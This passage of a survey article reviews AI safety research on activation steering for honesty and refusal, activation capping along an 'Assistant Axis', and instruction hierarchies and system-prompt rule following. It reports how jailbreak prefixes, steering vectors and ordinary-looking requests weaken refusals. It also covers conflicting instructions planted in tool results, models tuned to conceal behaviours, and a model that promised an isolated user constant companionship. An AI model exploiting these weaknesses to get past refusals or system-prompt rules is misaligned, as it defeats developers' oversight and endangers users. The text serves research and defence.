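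Steering also had side effects on prompts that Raj had not used to set its strength. Raj chose strengths that lowered scores by no more than three percentage points on any of three tests of knowledge and reasoning. At those strengths, accuracy on a fourth test, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, fell by an average of 10.24 points. The sample contained only 64 problems, so most of the individual drops were not statistically significant. Steering towards one trait can also change others, including how reliably a model refuses harmful requests under jailbreaks.

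### One honesty direction in four new settings

Results from larger models are more encouraging. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty in written answers.

Herbster and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asks about it. In each scenario, one system prompt instructs the model to report the mistake truthfully and another instructs it to deflect. They recorded the model's activations while it wrote both replies, averaged them over each reply, and trained a simple classifier to tell honest replies from dishonest ones. The classifier gave them an honesty direction v̂, scaled to length 1, and a boundary m. For a token with activations h, the dot product ρ =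 h · v̂ measures how far h lies along the honesty direction. If ρ is below m, the token looks more like part of a dishonest reply.

Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token. Herbster and colleagues compared it with two selective methods that change a token only if ρ < m. One, which can be called target steering, moves the token to a fixed point s within the honest range:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂.

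The other, mirror steering, moves it in proportion to its distance from the boundary:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂,

where α sets the strength. At α = 1, the token lands as far above the boundary as it was below it. Tokens just under the boundary hardly move.

The table gives the results for Llama. The first column of results shows honesty scores from 0 to 100 on new scenarios in which the system prompt told the model to deflect. The MASK benchmark tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

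| Steering | Honesty when told to deflect | MASK honesty | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Uniform | 75 | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Target | 77 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 75.5% | 78.9% |

All three methods raised MASK honesty by more than 20 points, although Herbster and colleagues had built the direction from different scenarios. The gains were largest on questions about known facts and smaller on questions about statistics.

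The direction also worked in three other settings:

- **A deception game.** In Among Us, impostors have to lie to the crewmates to win. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering.
- **Hidden behaviours.** AuditBench consists of models that researchers have fine-tuned to conceal a particular behaviour. An investigator program uncovered 83% to 91% of these behaviours with the selective methods and 42% to 44% without steering.
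- **Harmful fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning Llama on risky financial advice lowered its MASK honesty to 46.2%. Steering with the direction from the original model raised it to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method.

In the game test, the 80% from mirror steering is stronger evidence that honesty made impostors lose than the 95% from target steering. Herbster and colleagues left uniform steering out of this test because it damages general ability, and impostors might then lose by playing badly rather than by being honest. Target steering lowered Llama's MMLU score even more, so the same objection applies to its result.

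Prompt shift also explains why target steering lowers MMLU scores. Herbster and colleagues set the boundary between "honest" and "dishonest" tokens using replies about admitting or hiding mistakes. On ordinary questions, many of Llama's tokens fell on the "dishonest" side, so target steering made large changes to answers that needed no correction. Mirror steering made only small changes to tokens near the boundary, which limited the damage. On Qwen, target steering for honesty did not have this problem.

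### Why these results look better

Selective steering explains little of the improvement in honesty, since uniform steering raised the MASK score nearly as much. The main advantage of steering selectively, as the mirror method does, is that it has fewer side effects. The way the direction is computed also explains little of the improvement, since on Llama the classifier's honesty direction was almost the same as the one contrastive activation addition would give, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 across layers.

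Other differences could matter more. Herbster and colleagues built their vector from whole replies the model had written, rather than from the activations at a single answer letter, so it could not pick up a preference for (A) or (B). They also steered every token, including those in the prompt, while Tan and colleagues added the vector only at the last token. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the reply, honesty under the deflecting system prompt reached 38 to 42, compared with 62 to 77 when they also steered the prompt. They studied honesty in depth, whereas Tan and colleagues tested dozens of behaviours, some much easier to steer than others.

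The larger models may also have helped, but size alone does not make steering reliable. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many showed no improvement, and some got worse.

Another difference is that Herbster and colleagues report averages, while Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues counted the inputs that moved the wrong way. A 27.6-point rise on MASK could mean that steering turned 27.6% of answers from dishonest to honest and none the other way, or that it turned 37.6% honest and another 10% dishonest. The strong averages therefore do not show that reversals have gone away. To find out, researchers would have to compare the answers to each prompt with and without steering, and repeat the comparison because the wording of the answers varies from one attempt to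 the next.

### Steering compared with prompting

A developer can also ask for honest answers in the system prompt. In the scenarios about admitting mistakes, Llama scored 93 for honesty without steering when the system prompt told it to be truthful. With the best steering method, it scored 77 when the system prompt told it to deflect. These scores don't rank the two approaches, because steering had to counteract the instruction to deflect, but they suggest that steering is most useful when instructions are missing, ineffective or opposed to the desired behavior.

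Prompting has often outperformed activation steering in direct comparisons. Herbster and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues in which prompting or fine-tuning did better than steering. They attribute much of the gap to the quality of the examples used to build the steering vector and to the choice of layer.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) offer another explanation in *Steer Like the LLM*. They treated an instruction as a kind of steering and measured its effect by running the same reply through a model with and without the instruction, then subtracting the activations at each token. An instruction to be sycophantic changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. Ordinary steering makes the same change at every token, so it imitates the effect of a prompt poorly.

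They then trained steering methods to imitate prompting more closely. For each token, the method calculates a strength from the token's own activations,

strength = max(0, h · w + b),

and multiplies the steering vector by it, with w and b learned from examples of successful prompting. The best versions did better than existing steering methods on three benchmarks of longer answers, and compared well with prompting on two of them.

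Heyman and Vandeputte's method and the selective methods of Herbster and colleagues all adjust how strongly they steer each token but use the same direction for every prompt. The strength can fall to zero, which lets these methods avoid disturbing tokens that need no correction. But it cannot become negative, so when they steer a prompt on which the direction has the opposite of its intended effect, they still push the model the wrong way.

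## What steering does to refusals on prompts it was not tuned on

A steering vector can have its intended effect and also cause unintended changes in behaviour. The most important of these for safety are changes in refusals, and Goyal and Daumé (2026) show in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that the usual tests can miss them.

### Three checks and one experiment

Goyal and Daumé propose three checks to run alongside the test of the intended effect:

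- **Unrelated abilities.** Does the steered model still write fluently and score as well on tests of knowledge and mathematics?
- **Closely related behaviour.** If the steering is meant to stop the model refusing harmless requests, does the model still refuse harmful ones?
- **Related behaviour under shift.** Does the model still refuse harmful requests that look different from the ones used to build the vector, such as requests inside a jailbreak?

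They reviewed 12 earlier works on steering. Most covered only the first check or none, two covered the second, and none covered the third.

Goyal and Daumé's main experiment used steering to reduce over-refusal in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared five methods. Four add a vector to the activations and differ in how they compute it. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, finds a direction for mistaken refusals, subtracts some of its overlap with the direction for justified refusals, and removes the resulting direction from the activations. Each method had 256 training examples, plus 100 for choosing settings. For the third check, they put each of 25 jailbreak prefixes in front of each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 2,500 adversarial prompts.

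The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Safety is 1 minus the harmfulness score that Llama Guard 2, a guard classifier, gave the answers.

| Method | Compliance with harmless requests that look harmful | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference in means | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
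| Supervised vector | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.30 |

All five methods reduced over-refusal on this test, and four of them kept safety on plain harmful requests within 0.04 of its original 0.97. Under jailbreaks, safety started at 0.55 and fell by 0.19 to 0.30, which Goyal and Daumé describe as a drop of 35% to 55% because they measure it relative to the starting value.

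Safety under jailbreaks fell less on the other models. It fell by 0.05 to 0.18 on Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.10 to 0.16 on Gemma-2-2B, both of which started at 0.60. On Llama-3.2-3B, it fell by 0.08 to 0.15 from 0.92.

Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones, which partly explains the good results on plain harmful requests. They would have rejected a strength that badly damaged plain refusals, but they did not select for refusals under jailbreaks. The 2,500 adversarial prompts contain only 25 different prefixes, so the size of the drop could be quite different with another 25.

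### Why disguised requests suffer more

Goyal and Daumé explain the gap with a two-dimensional plot of one layer's activations at the last token of each prompt. Harmful requests with a jailbreak prefix lay close to harmless requests, while plain harmful requests lay further away. The steering vector pushes activations that resemble those of harmless requests towards compliance, so it would push the requests with a jailbreak prefix the same way.

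The plots look similar for all four models, but they are weak evidence for this explanation. Each plot shows only the two directions, out of thousands, along which the activations vary most. Those directions may reflect a prompt's length or format more than whether the model will refuse it, and two groups that overlap in the plot may be far apart in other directions. Goyal and Daumé don't report how much of the variation the two directions capture, or the distances between the groups in the full space. A more direct test would measure where each disguised request lies along the steering vector, then check whether that position predicts which requests the model starts to answer.

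Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. The unsteered model refused almost all plain harmful requests but only about half of those disguised with jailbreaks, so the same push from steering would change many more answers in the second group. With the difference-in-means vector on Llama-3.1-8B, the odds of a safe answer fell from about 32 to 1 to 13 to 1 on plain requests, a factor of 2.4, and from 1.2 to 1 to 0.37 to 1 on jailbreaks, a factor of 3.3. These factors are much closer together than the drops in the share of safe answers, which were 0.04 and 0.28. If this is right, plain harmful requests are a poor test of steering, because the model's tendency to refuse can weaken a lot before many of its answers change.

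An equal push can't fully explain this, though. On Gemma-2-2B, every method raised safety on plain harmful requests by 0.04 but lowered it under jailbreaks by at least 0.10.

Goyal and Daumé found a similar pattern without jailbreaks. They steered models to answer from a supplied passage rather than from memory when the two disagreed. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering changed accuracy little on questions with no passage, but lowered it from 0.46 to 0.25 when the prompt included a passage on a related topic that did not answer the question. Users often paste in irrelevant material, so ordinary changes in prompts could cause this failure.

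### Vectors for other behaviours

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors that, unlike the over-refusal vectors, were not meant to affect refusals. They used contrastive activation addition to compute vectors for other behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They then steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer. They tested 100 harmful requests, both alone and inside two simple jailbreak templates.

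Steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points or cut it by up to 50, depending on the behaviour and the model. On plain requests, the changes were typically below 15 points, so testing only those would have missed most of the effect, as in the over-refusal experiment.

The behavior a steering vector was meant to produce did not reliably predict its effect on safety. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised attack success, which is unsurprising because a sycophantic model tends to go along with the user. But steering towards coordinating with other AI systems lowered attack success.

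Li and colleagues trace these effects to overlap with a **refusal direction**, which they computed by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. Steering vectors that point partly against this direction tend to weaken refusals, and those that point partly along it tend to strengthen them. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in vectors' effects on attack success under one template, but in the smallest model it explained almost none.

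A developer could calculate this overlap before running any jailbreaks and discard the worst vectors. But like agreement between training examples, the overlap does not show which prompts a vector will fail on. One vector that strengthens refusals also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models.

### Adding refusals to the training examples

Goyal and Daumé tried to protect refusals by adding training examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. Partial orthogonalisation has a similar safeguard built in, so they ran only the other four methods both with and without these examples.

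Under jailbreaks, the added examples made little difference for three of the methods, whose average loss of safety across the four models was 0.17 with or without them. The supervised vector did improve, and its loss on Llama-3.1-8B shrank from 0.32 to 0.19. But on a second, harder set of harmless requests, where it was meant to raise compliance, it raised compliance by 0.32 without the added examples and lowered it by 0.21 with them.

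The added requests were all plain, so the methods had no examples of what to preserve on other kinds of requests, such as jailbreaks. A developer could add jailbreaks too, but Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not protect against new kinds. The vector's safety would then depend on how well the developer's collection of harmful prompts matches what users send.

### Removing the part of the vector that weakens refusals

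If overlap with the refusal direction causes the damage, subtracting the overlap should repair it. With r̂ for the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, Li and colleagues replaced each vector v with

v − (v · r̂)r̂,

which has no component along r̂. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in attack success by only about 15% to 25%.

That is much less than one might expect from the 85% figure. The 85% measures how well overlap predicts the differences between vectors, while the subtraction tests how much of the damage the overlap causes. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, not only r̂, and that later layers may partly restore the subtracted component.

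Two of the same researchers, Li and Kasneci (2026), later had more success by learning which direction to remove. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, they searched for the direction whose removal best restored refusals on harmful prompts. The corrected vector had to keep nearly the same effect on the intended behaviour without increasing refusals of harmless prompts. The table gives the average attack success for three behaviours, over plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak.

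| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Li and Kasneci used only three of the six kinds of jailbreak to find the direction. On the other three, the original vectors raised attack success by up to 47.7 points, while the corrected vectors raised it by at most 4.4. This is the strongest result for any of these remedies on unfamiliar jailbreaks. However, it covers only three behaviours, which Li and Kasneci chose because they were the easiest to steer.

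The correction depends on three sets of prompts: harmful ones, harmless ones, and ones that elicit the intended behaviour. False refusals of harmless requests rose by 13.2 points when Li and Kasneci dropped the constraint on harmless prompts for one vector on Llama-3.1-8B, and by 50.4 points when they dropped both constraints. With both constraints, the rate of false refusals on requests that merely look harmful stayed within 3.2 points of the unsteered model's rate. The constraint on harmless prompts is based only on the harmless prompts in the training set, so a developer whose set contained no chemistry homework questions, for example, would have to check separately that the model still answers them.

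### Steering only when a condition fires

A developer can also steer only the prompts that appear harmful. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) uses a refusal vector to make the model refuse and a **condition vector**, c, to determine when to do so. The condition vector represents the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The software projects the model's activations, h, onto c and calculates the cosine similarity between h and the projection. If the similarity falls on the harmful side of a threshold, the software adds the refusal vector for the rest of the answer; otherwise, it leaves the model unchanged.

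Lee and colleagues computed the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and an equal number of ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. They tested it on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca instructions. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, steering raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3% and refusals of harmless ones from 1.0% to 2.4%. In Qwen 1.5, it raised refusals of harmful prompts from 45.8% to 90.7% and refusals of harmless ones from 0% to 2.2%.

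The test prompts were new but of the same kinds as the training prompts. Harmless requests about dangerous-sounding subjects are probably rare among ordinary Alpaca instructions, so the test provides little evidence about whether the condition would fire on them.

The proportion of harmful prompts matters too. Lee and colleagues set the threshold on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but in most products harmful ones are rare. Suppose 100 prompts in every 100,000 are harmful. At the rates for Qwen 1.5, the model would refuse about 91 of them, along with about 2,200 harmless ones. A developer would need to choose the threshold again using a mix of prompts closer to real traffic.

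One of their tests did use unfamiliar categories. They reversed the condition so that the model would answer only one kind of request, such as health questions, and refuse everything else. The model also refused requests from four categories not used to build the condition, including gambling and financial advice. The rule worked better when the permitted category was very different from the others. Refusing unfamiliar requests this way is easier than detecting a new kind of harm, because the condition only has to detect the permitted category, which it was built to do.

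Evidence on new kinds of harm is less encouraging. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained an activation probe to trigger refusal steering. When they withheld the hardest category of a test set from training, the probe scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one only 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a closely matched set of harmful and harmless prompts, it did so about 99% of the time.

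Steering did no better than the simpler method of returning a fixed refusal whenever the same probe fired. When the aim is only to refuse, a conditional system is in effect a classifier, and it is only as reliable on new prompts as that classifier.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues criticise thresholds of this kind as largely heuristic. Their alternative, *AlphaSteer* (2025), makes the steering vector depend on the prompt by multiplying the activations by a learned matrix Δ:

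h′ = h + λΔh.

They choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for a sample of harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for a sample of harmful ones. They report that models steered this way refuse jailbreaks more often than models steered with earlier methods, and largely keep their general abilities.

The formula also shows where the protection for harmless prompts ends. Any new prompt's activations can be split into a part that is a combination of the sampled harmless activations and a remainder, e. The matrix gives almost nothing for the first part, so

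Δh ≈ Δe.

If the new prompt resembles the sample, e is small and steering barely affects it. A harmless prompt in a language or format missing from the sample may have a large e, and then the method doesn't guarantee that Δe is small. The developer no longer has to choose a threshold, but does need a sample that covers the harmless traffic.

### Capping activations

A developer can try to keep the model in its usual state instead of looking for harmful prompts. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Oxford computed a direction that separates a model's default character from others it can play. They instructed models to play 275 roles, such as a poet or a consultant, and asked each role 240 questions. The direction, called the **Assistant Axis**, is the average activation when the model answers as itself minus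 the average when it fully plays a role.

**Activation capping** stops the activations from moving too far from the default end of this axis. With v̂ for the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ for the threshold,

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h · v̂)v̂.

This is the target steering that Herbster and colleagues used for honesty, with the target set at the boundary τ. It raises projections below τ to exactly τ and leaves higher ones unchanged. Lu and colleagues applied it in 8 neighbouring layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B.

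Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts in which a jailbreak gave the model a harmful role. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Such jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without capping, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed with it. Lu and colleagues also used these prompts and ability tests to choose the layers and the threshold, so a developer may see somewhat weaker results on new prompts.

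The study also examined ordinary conversations, with other AI models playing the users. The activations stayed near the default end of the axis in conversations about coding and writing. They drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, although the simulated users were not attempting a jailbreak. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis. A change in what users talk about could therefore move a model away from its default character.

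The evidence that capping helps in emotional conversations comes from a few case studies. In one, a simulated user became increasingly isolated, and Qwen promised to be their constant companion. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen instead encouraged contact with other people. The researchers did not measure how often capping changes the outcome across many such conversations, or test it with real users.

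Capping also depends on which prompts a developer uses to define the normal range. Lu and colleagues set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of 912,000 answers, most of them from models playing roles. The model's average answer when it isn't playing a role lies near this threshold, so even a small shift in the model's typical state could make capping act on ordinary answers.

Changing the language produces such a shift. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the procedure for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, with fewer roles and questions. The model's average default state was above the English threshold in English but below it in each of the other 30 languages, so capping would alter the model's normal state in those languages. The gap was generally largest for languages with little text on the web.

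The axis carried over to other languages better than the threshold did. The axes for the 30 languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 to the English axis, ranging from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Yoo and colleagues also tested steering along the axis against one jailbreak in nine languages. Strong steering towards the default end cut the rate of harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%, and the English axis worked almost as well as each language's own.

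Yoo and colleagues did not generate answers with capping switched on, so its effect on users who write in other languages is unknown. It might make answers worse, or it might make the model safer in languages where jailbreaks succeed more often. They suggest that developers may need to calibrate thresholds separately for each language. Doing so would require enough examples in every language and a rule for conversations that mix languages.

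## When models stop following the system prompt

Steering changes a model's activations directly. A system prompt changes them through text, so a developer can write one without access to the model's internals. Its effect depends on how the model processes that text along with the rest of the conversation, including users' messages.

### A priority that models learn

The system prompt reaches the model in the same sequence of tokens as the user's messages, the model's earlier answers and the results of any tools, usually with special markers to show where each begins. The program doesn't enforce the system prompt's priority, so the markers help only if the model has learned what they mean. Mu and colleagues found that the published format for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model they tested in early 2025, put the system prompt at the start without a marker.

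AI companies therefore train models to follow an **instruction hierarchy**, an order of precedence for conflicting instructions. OpenAI ranks system messages first, then developer, user and tool messages. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from companies that build products on its models, and tool messages from sources such as web pages the model has opened.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define this order formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers and Cᵢ the set of answers that role i allows, starting with the highest-ranking role. Then

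Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any answer in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model should therefore follow a user's instruction as long as some answer satisfies both that instruction and every higher-ranked one. Suppose the system prompt bans the word "pixel" and a user asks what a pixel is. The model can still help by describing a "picture element". If the user asks it to print the banned word, no answer satisfies both instructions, and the model should ignore the request.

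The definition is exact, but the model has to recognise from the text whether two instructions conflict, and it can miss a conflict or see one that isn't there. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a related failure, in which the model internally gives the user's request more weight than the system prompt. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), training uses a fixed set of role labels, so models learn fewer than five levels of priority, and it is unclear whether they can handle more.

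Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks with a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and a short program that checks the answer. A second model fills the slot with a message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction, tests the message, and revises it based on the result. GPT-5-Mini earns a reward when its answer passes the check. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system prompt marks as not confidential, and refusing these requests counts as a failure.

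After the training, the average score across 16 tests of resistance to conflicting instructions rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The score rose from 84% to 95% on conversations in which OpenAI's human testers had made user messages conflict with system messages, but stayed at 86% on conflicts between system and developer messages. The training also made the model somewhat worse in ordinary use, where the share of its chat answers that beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

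Without the harmless tasks in training, the model resisted conflicting instructions slightly better, but its average score on tests of over-refusal fell from 0.950 to 0.831, where 1 is best. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes another training method that mixes the two kinds of prompt. A model rewrites half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt.

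### Ordinary requests that break a rule

A user can break a system prompt's rules without trying to. To study this, Mu and colleagues collected real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customised versions of ChatGPT, and from HuggingChat, a similar service for open models. The prompts averaged 5.1 rules that a tester could check objectively, such as answering only in English.

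Their benchmark, RealGuardrails, uses 14 of these prompts, lightly edited, with an added rule to stay on task. In 239 handwritten cases, the user makes a request that either fits the rules or plainly conflicts with them, without using jailbreak tactics. Another 504 cases first show the model examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, which may distract it from its instructions.

In one handwritten case, the system prompt instructs an assistant to write cold emails to sales prospects and not to engage with other topics. The user can't work out how to cancel an Apple TV subscription and asks for a cold email to Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, requesting help. GPT-4o replied that it could help only with sales emails, but Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email. The user isn't attempting an attack, and the request uses the product's own term, "cold email". A developer who tested the assistant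 only on sales requests would not have found this failure.

Newer models still fail some of these tests. In Guo and colleagues' versions, GPT-5-Mini passed 82% of the handwritten cases and 88% of the distractor cases. After hierarchy training, it passed 89% and 95%, a substantial improvement, especially since the training tasks were much simpler than the tests. It still failed about one in nine handwritten cases.

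In *IH-Benchmark*, a broader comparison, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on 499 scenarios in which a user's request conflicts with the system prompt, running each scenario five times. The models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average, compared with a 96.6% success rate on similar scenarios without a conflict.

In some scenarios, the user asks directly for what the system prompt forbids. In others, the user makes an ordinary-looking request that would lead to forbidden output, such as asking for "a couple of examples" when the word "example" is banned.

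| Model | Kept to the rule, direct request | Kept to the rule, ordinary-looking request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 99.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.8% | 92.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 96.3% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.5% | 89.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Average of 32 | 85.8% | 83.1% |

The average difference is small, but Grok 4.20 broke the rule almost four times as often when the request looked ordinary as when it openly challenged the rule, and Claude Opus 4.6 more than twice as often. McCauley and colleagues suggest that an open challenge makes the conflict easier to recognise. If so, tests that use only blunt attempts to break the rules will tend to underestimate how often ordinary users cause a model to break them by accident. Most of the scenarios involve rules about harmless things like banned words, to separate the question of which instruction takes priority from the model's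 other safety training. They may therefore overstate the risk for a rule that the model would follow anyway, such as one against helping with weapons.

Compliance depends more on the kind of rule than on the kind of request. Models stayed within permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time, but obeyed a ban on all tool use only 53.2% of the time. The compliance rate for one rule is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for another, even within the same system prompt.

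Developers can improve compliance by rewriting the rule. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses to the rule, such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override it, average compliance on direct requests rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. But the same wording can help one model much more than another. In separate tests, tool results contained instructions that conflicted with the user's task. A detailed warning in the system prompt raised compliance from 31.0% to 88.9% for Grok 4.20, but only from 31.6% to 35.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. A company that switches models needs to test its system prompt again, even if its users' prompts stay the same.

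### Many rules at once

Adding rules to a system prompt can also make models less likely to follow them. Mu and colleagues added between 1 and 20 rules of the form "if this happens, write that" to a real system prompt for a text adventure game, then sent messages that should trigger the rules. The pass rates of five models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, approached zero as the number of rules rose to 20. The test involved no conflicting instructions, attacks or long documents.

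*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports a similar experiment with newer models and much longer lists. Each model had to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules, most of them requiring or banning particular words. By 80 rules, none of the five models produced an essay that followed them all.

Such results sound worse than they are. If a model follows each of N rules with probability p, independently of the others, it follows all of them with probability

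pᴺ.

If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow every rule in 60% of its answers when there are 10 rules, but in only 1.7% when there are 80. A low rate of perfect answers could also come from a single rule that the model often breaks, because five of the harder rules appeared in every list.

For safety, a developer mainly needs to know how often the model breaks the few most important rules, and whether the rest of the prompt makes this more likely. Extra instructions can have this effect. Llama 3.1 8B did significantly worse on the handwritten cases when Mu and colleagues added a list of banned words to system prompts. Even if the model follows a safety rule on its own, the developer should therefore also test that rule inside the full system prompt, including all the rules about tone and formatting.

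Mu and colleagues tried several fixes that do not require retraining. Having the model check and edit its own answer gave mixed results. Classifier-free guidance, which adjusts next-token probabilities, worked better on a standard Llama model but did little for one the team had already trained to follow system prompts.

### Rules over a long conversation

OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards work less reliably in long exchanges. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) measured how quickly Llama 3.1 8B loses track of its rules in 240 simulated conversations of four to eight user messages. The simulated users set rules for the answers, such as a word limit, and later added, changed or withdrew some. The model followed 88.7% of the active rules in its first answer and 65.3% in its eighth.

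The later answers also came after more rule changes, so length may not be the only cause. The model followed withdrawn rules in 11% of the answers where this could be checked, so part of the difficulty was distinguishing current rules from withdrawn ones. A safety rule in a system prompt normally stays the same throughout, which should make it easier to follow.

Having the model write down the current rules before each answer lowered the overall share of active rules it followed from 79% to 59%. Only 0.3% of its lists were correct, because it left out rules and invented others, and it then wrote its answers with a faulty list in its context. Varshney and Yadav then trained the model to keep the list, and it got the list right 92% of the time on familiar kinds of rules. But it also followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before training. Only a further round of training, which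 contrasted answers that followed withdrawn rules with answers that didn't, fixed this.

Larger models are much better at continuing to follow rules. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) had a simulated user set one lasting rule, then make related requests without repeating it. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, fulfilled both the request and the rule in 90.9% of answers at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, falling from 64% to 54%. The other six followed rules about numbers, format and logic in 94.4% of answers at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50, a difference of three answers out of 72.

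These tests are small, and for some models Zhu and Yuan's scores for each type of rule do not match their overall scores, so the exact figures deserve caution. Still, the tests suggest that 50 turns of friendly conversation have little effect on most of these models. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, found larger losses among mostly open models, using rules taken from real chats. Over 50 turns, accuracy on a single rule fell by 26% on average, and by up to 12% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When the user replaced the rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its starting level and then fell faster than before.

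A model that breaks a rule can usually still state it. Zhu and Yuan copied each failed conversation and asked the model in the copy to state the rule, which it could do in 70 of 79 cases. In another benchmark, *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), Grok 4.5 took into account that a user owned a cat and that lilies are toxic to cats, but still recommended other flowers that are toxic to cats. A developer therefore learns little about whether a model will follow its instructions by asking whether it remembers them.

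The type of request a user makes can matter more than the length of the conversation. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with firm limits, such as a maximum budget, and a system prompt that told them to track those limits. A simulated user then either wrote "Continue" several times or asked for improvements, such as making the proposal more novel or adding a component. On a 0-to-4 scale, the requests for improvements lowered adherence to the limits by about 0.33 points more than "Continue" did over the same number of turns.

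Kruthof also counted the conversations in which a model could restate the limits correctly but its final proposal stretched or broke at least one. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share was 7.9% for GPT-5.4 and 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the share for GPT-5.4 was 42.1%, so these levels depend heavily on how strictly the judge reads a limit. Human raters confirmed that violations were more common under pressure. They found an outright violation in 7.7% of proposals written in response to a single request and 36.6% of those written under pressure to improve. People very often ask chatbots for a better version, and a test set of single requests would miss the effect of doing so.

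All four experiments on conversation length test limits set by the user or for a particular task, rather than rules in a system prompt. The distractor cases in RealGuardrails do test system prompts. Mu and colleagues found that unrelated examples generally distracted models more when spread over several turns than when placed in one message, and that the distraction grew as the number of examples rose from 5 to 20. OpenAI has described a similar weakness in agents. Its earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during a task as a new goal and lost track of earlier limits. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles these messages better.

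Repeating a rule helps because the model can usually recall it but fails to apply it. Zhu and Yuan recovered 62% of the lost compliance by putting the current rule before each request, which used 13% more tokens. But the reminder has to be up to date. When the user had changed the rule, a reminder of the old version made models follow that version 74.3% of the time. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the higher-priority instruction after the user's message made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. For the version with hierarchy training, reminders and similar additions helped less and reduced capability more, and some made it less robust.

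### What a safety prompt changes

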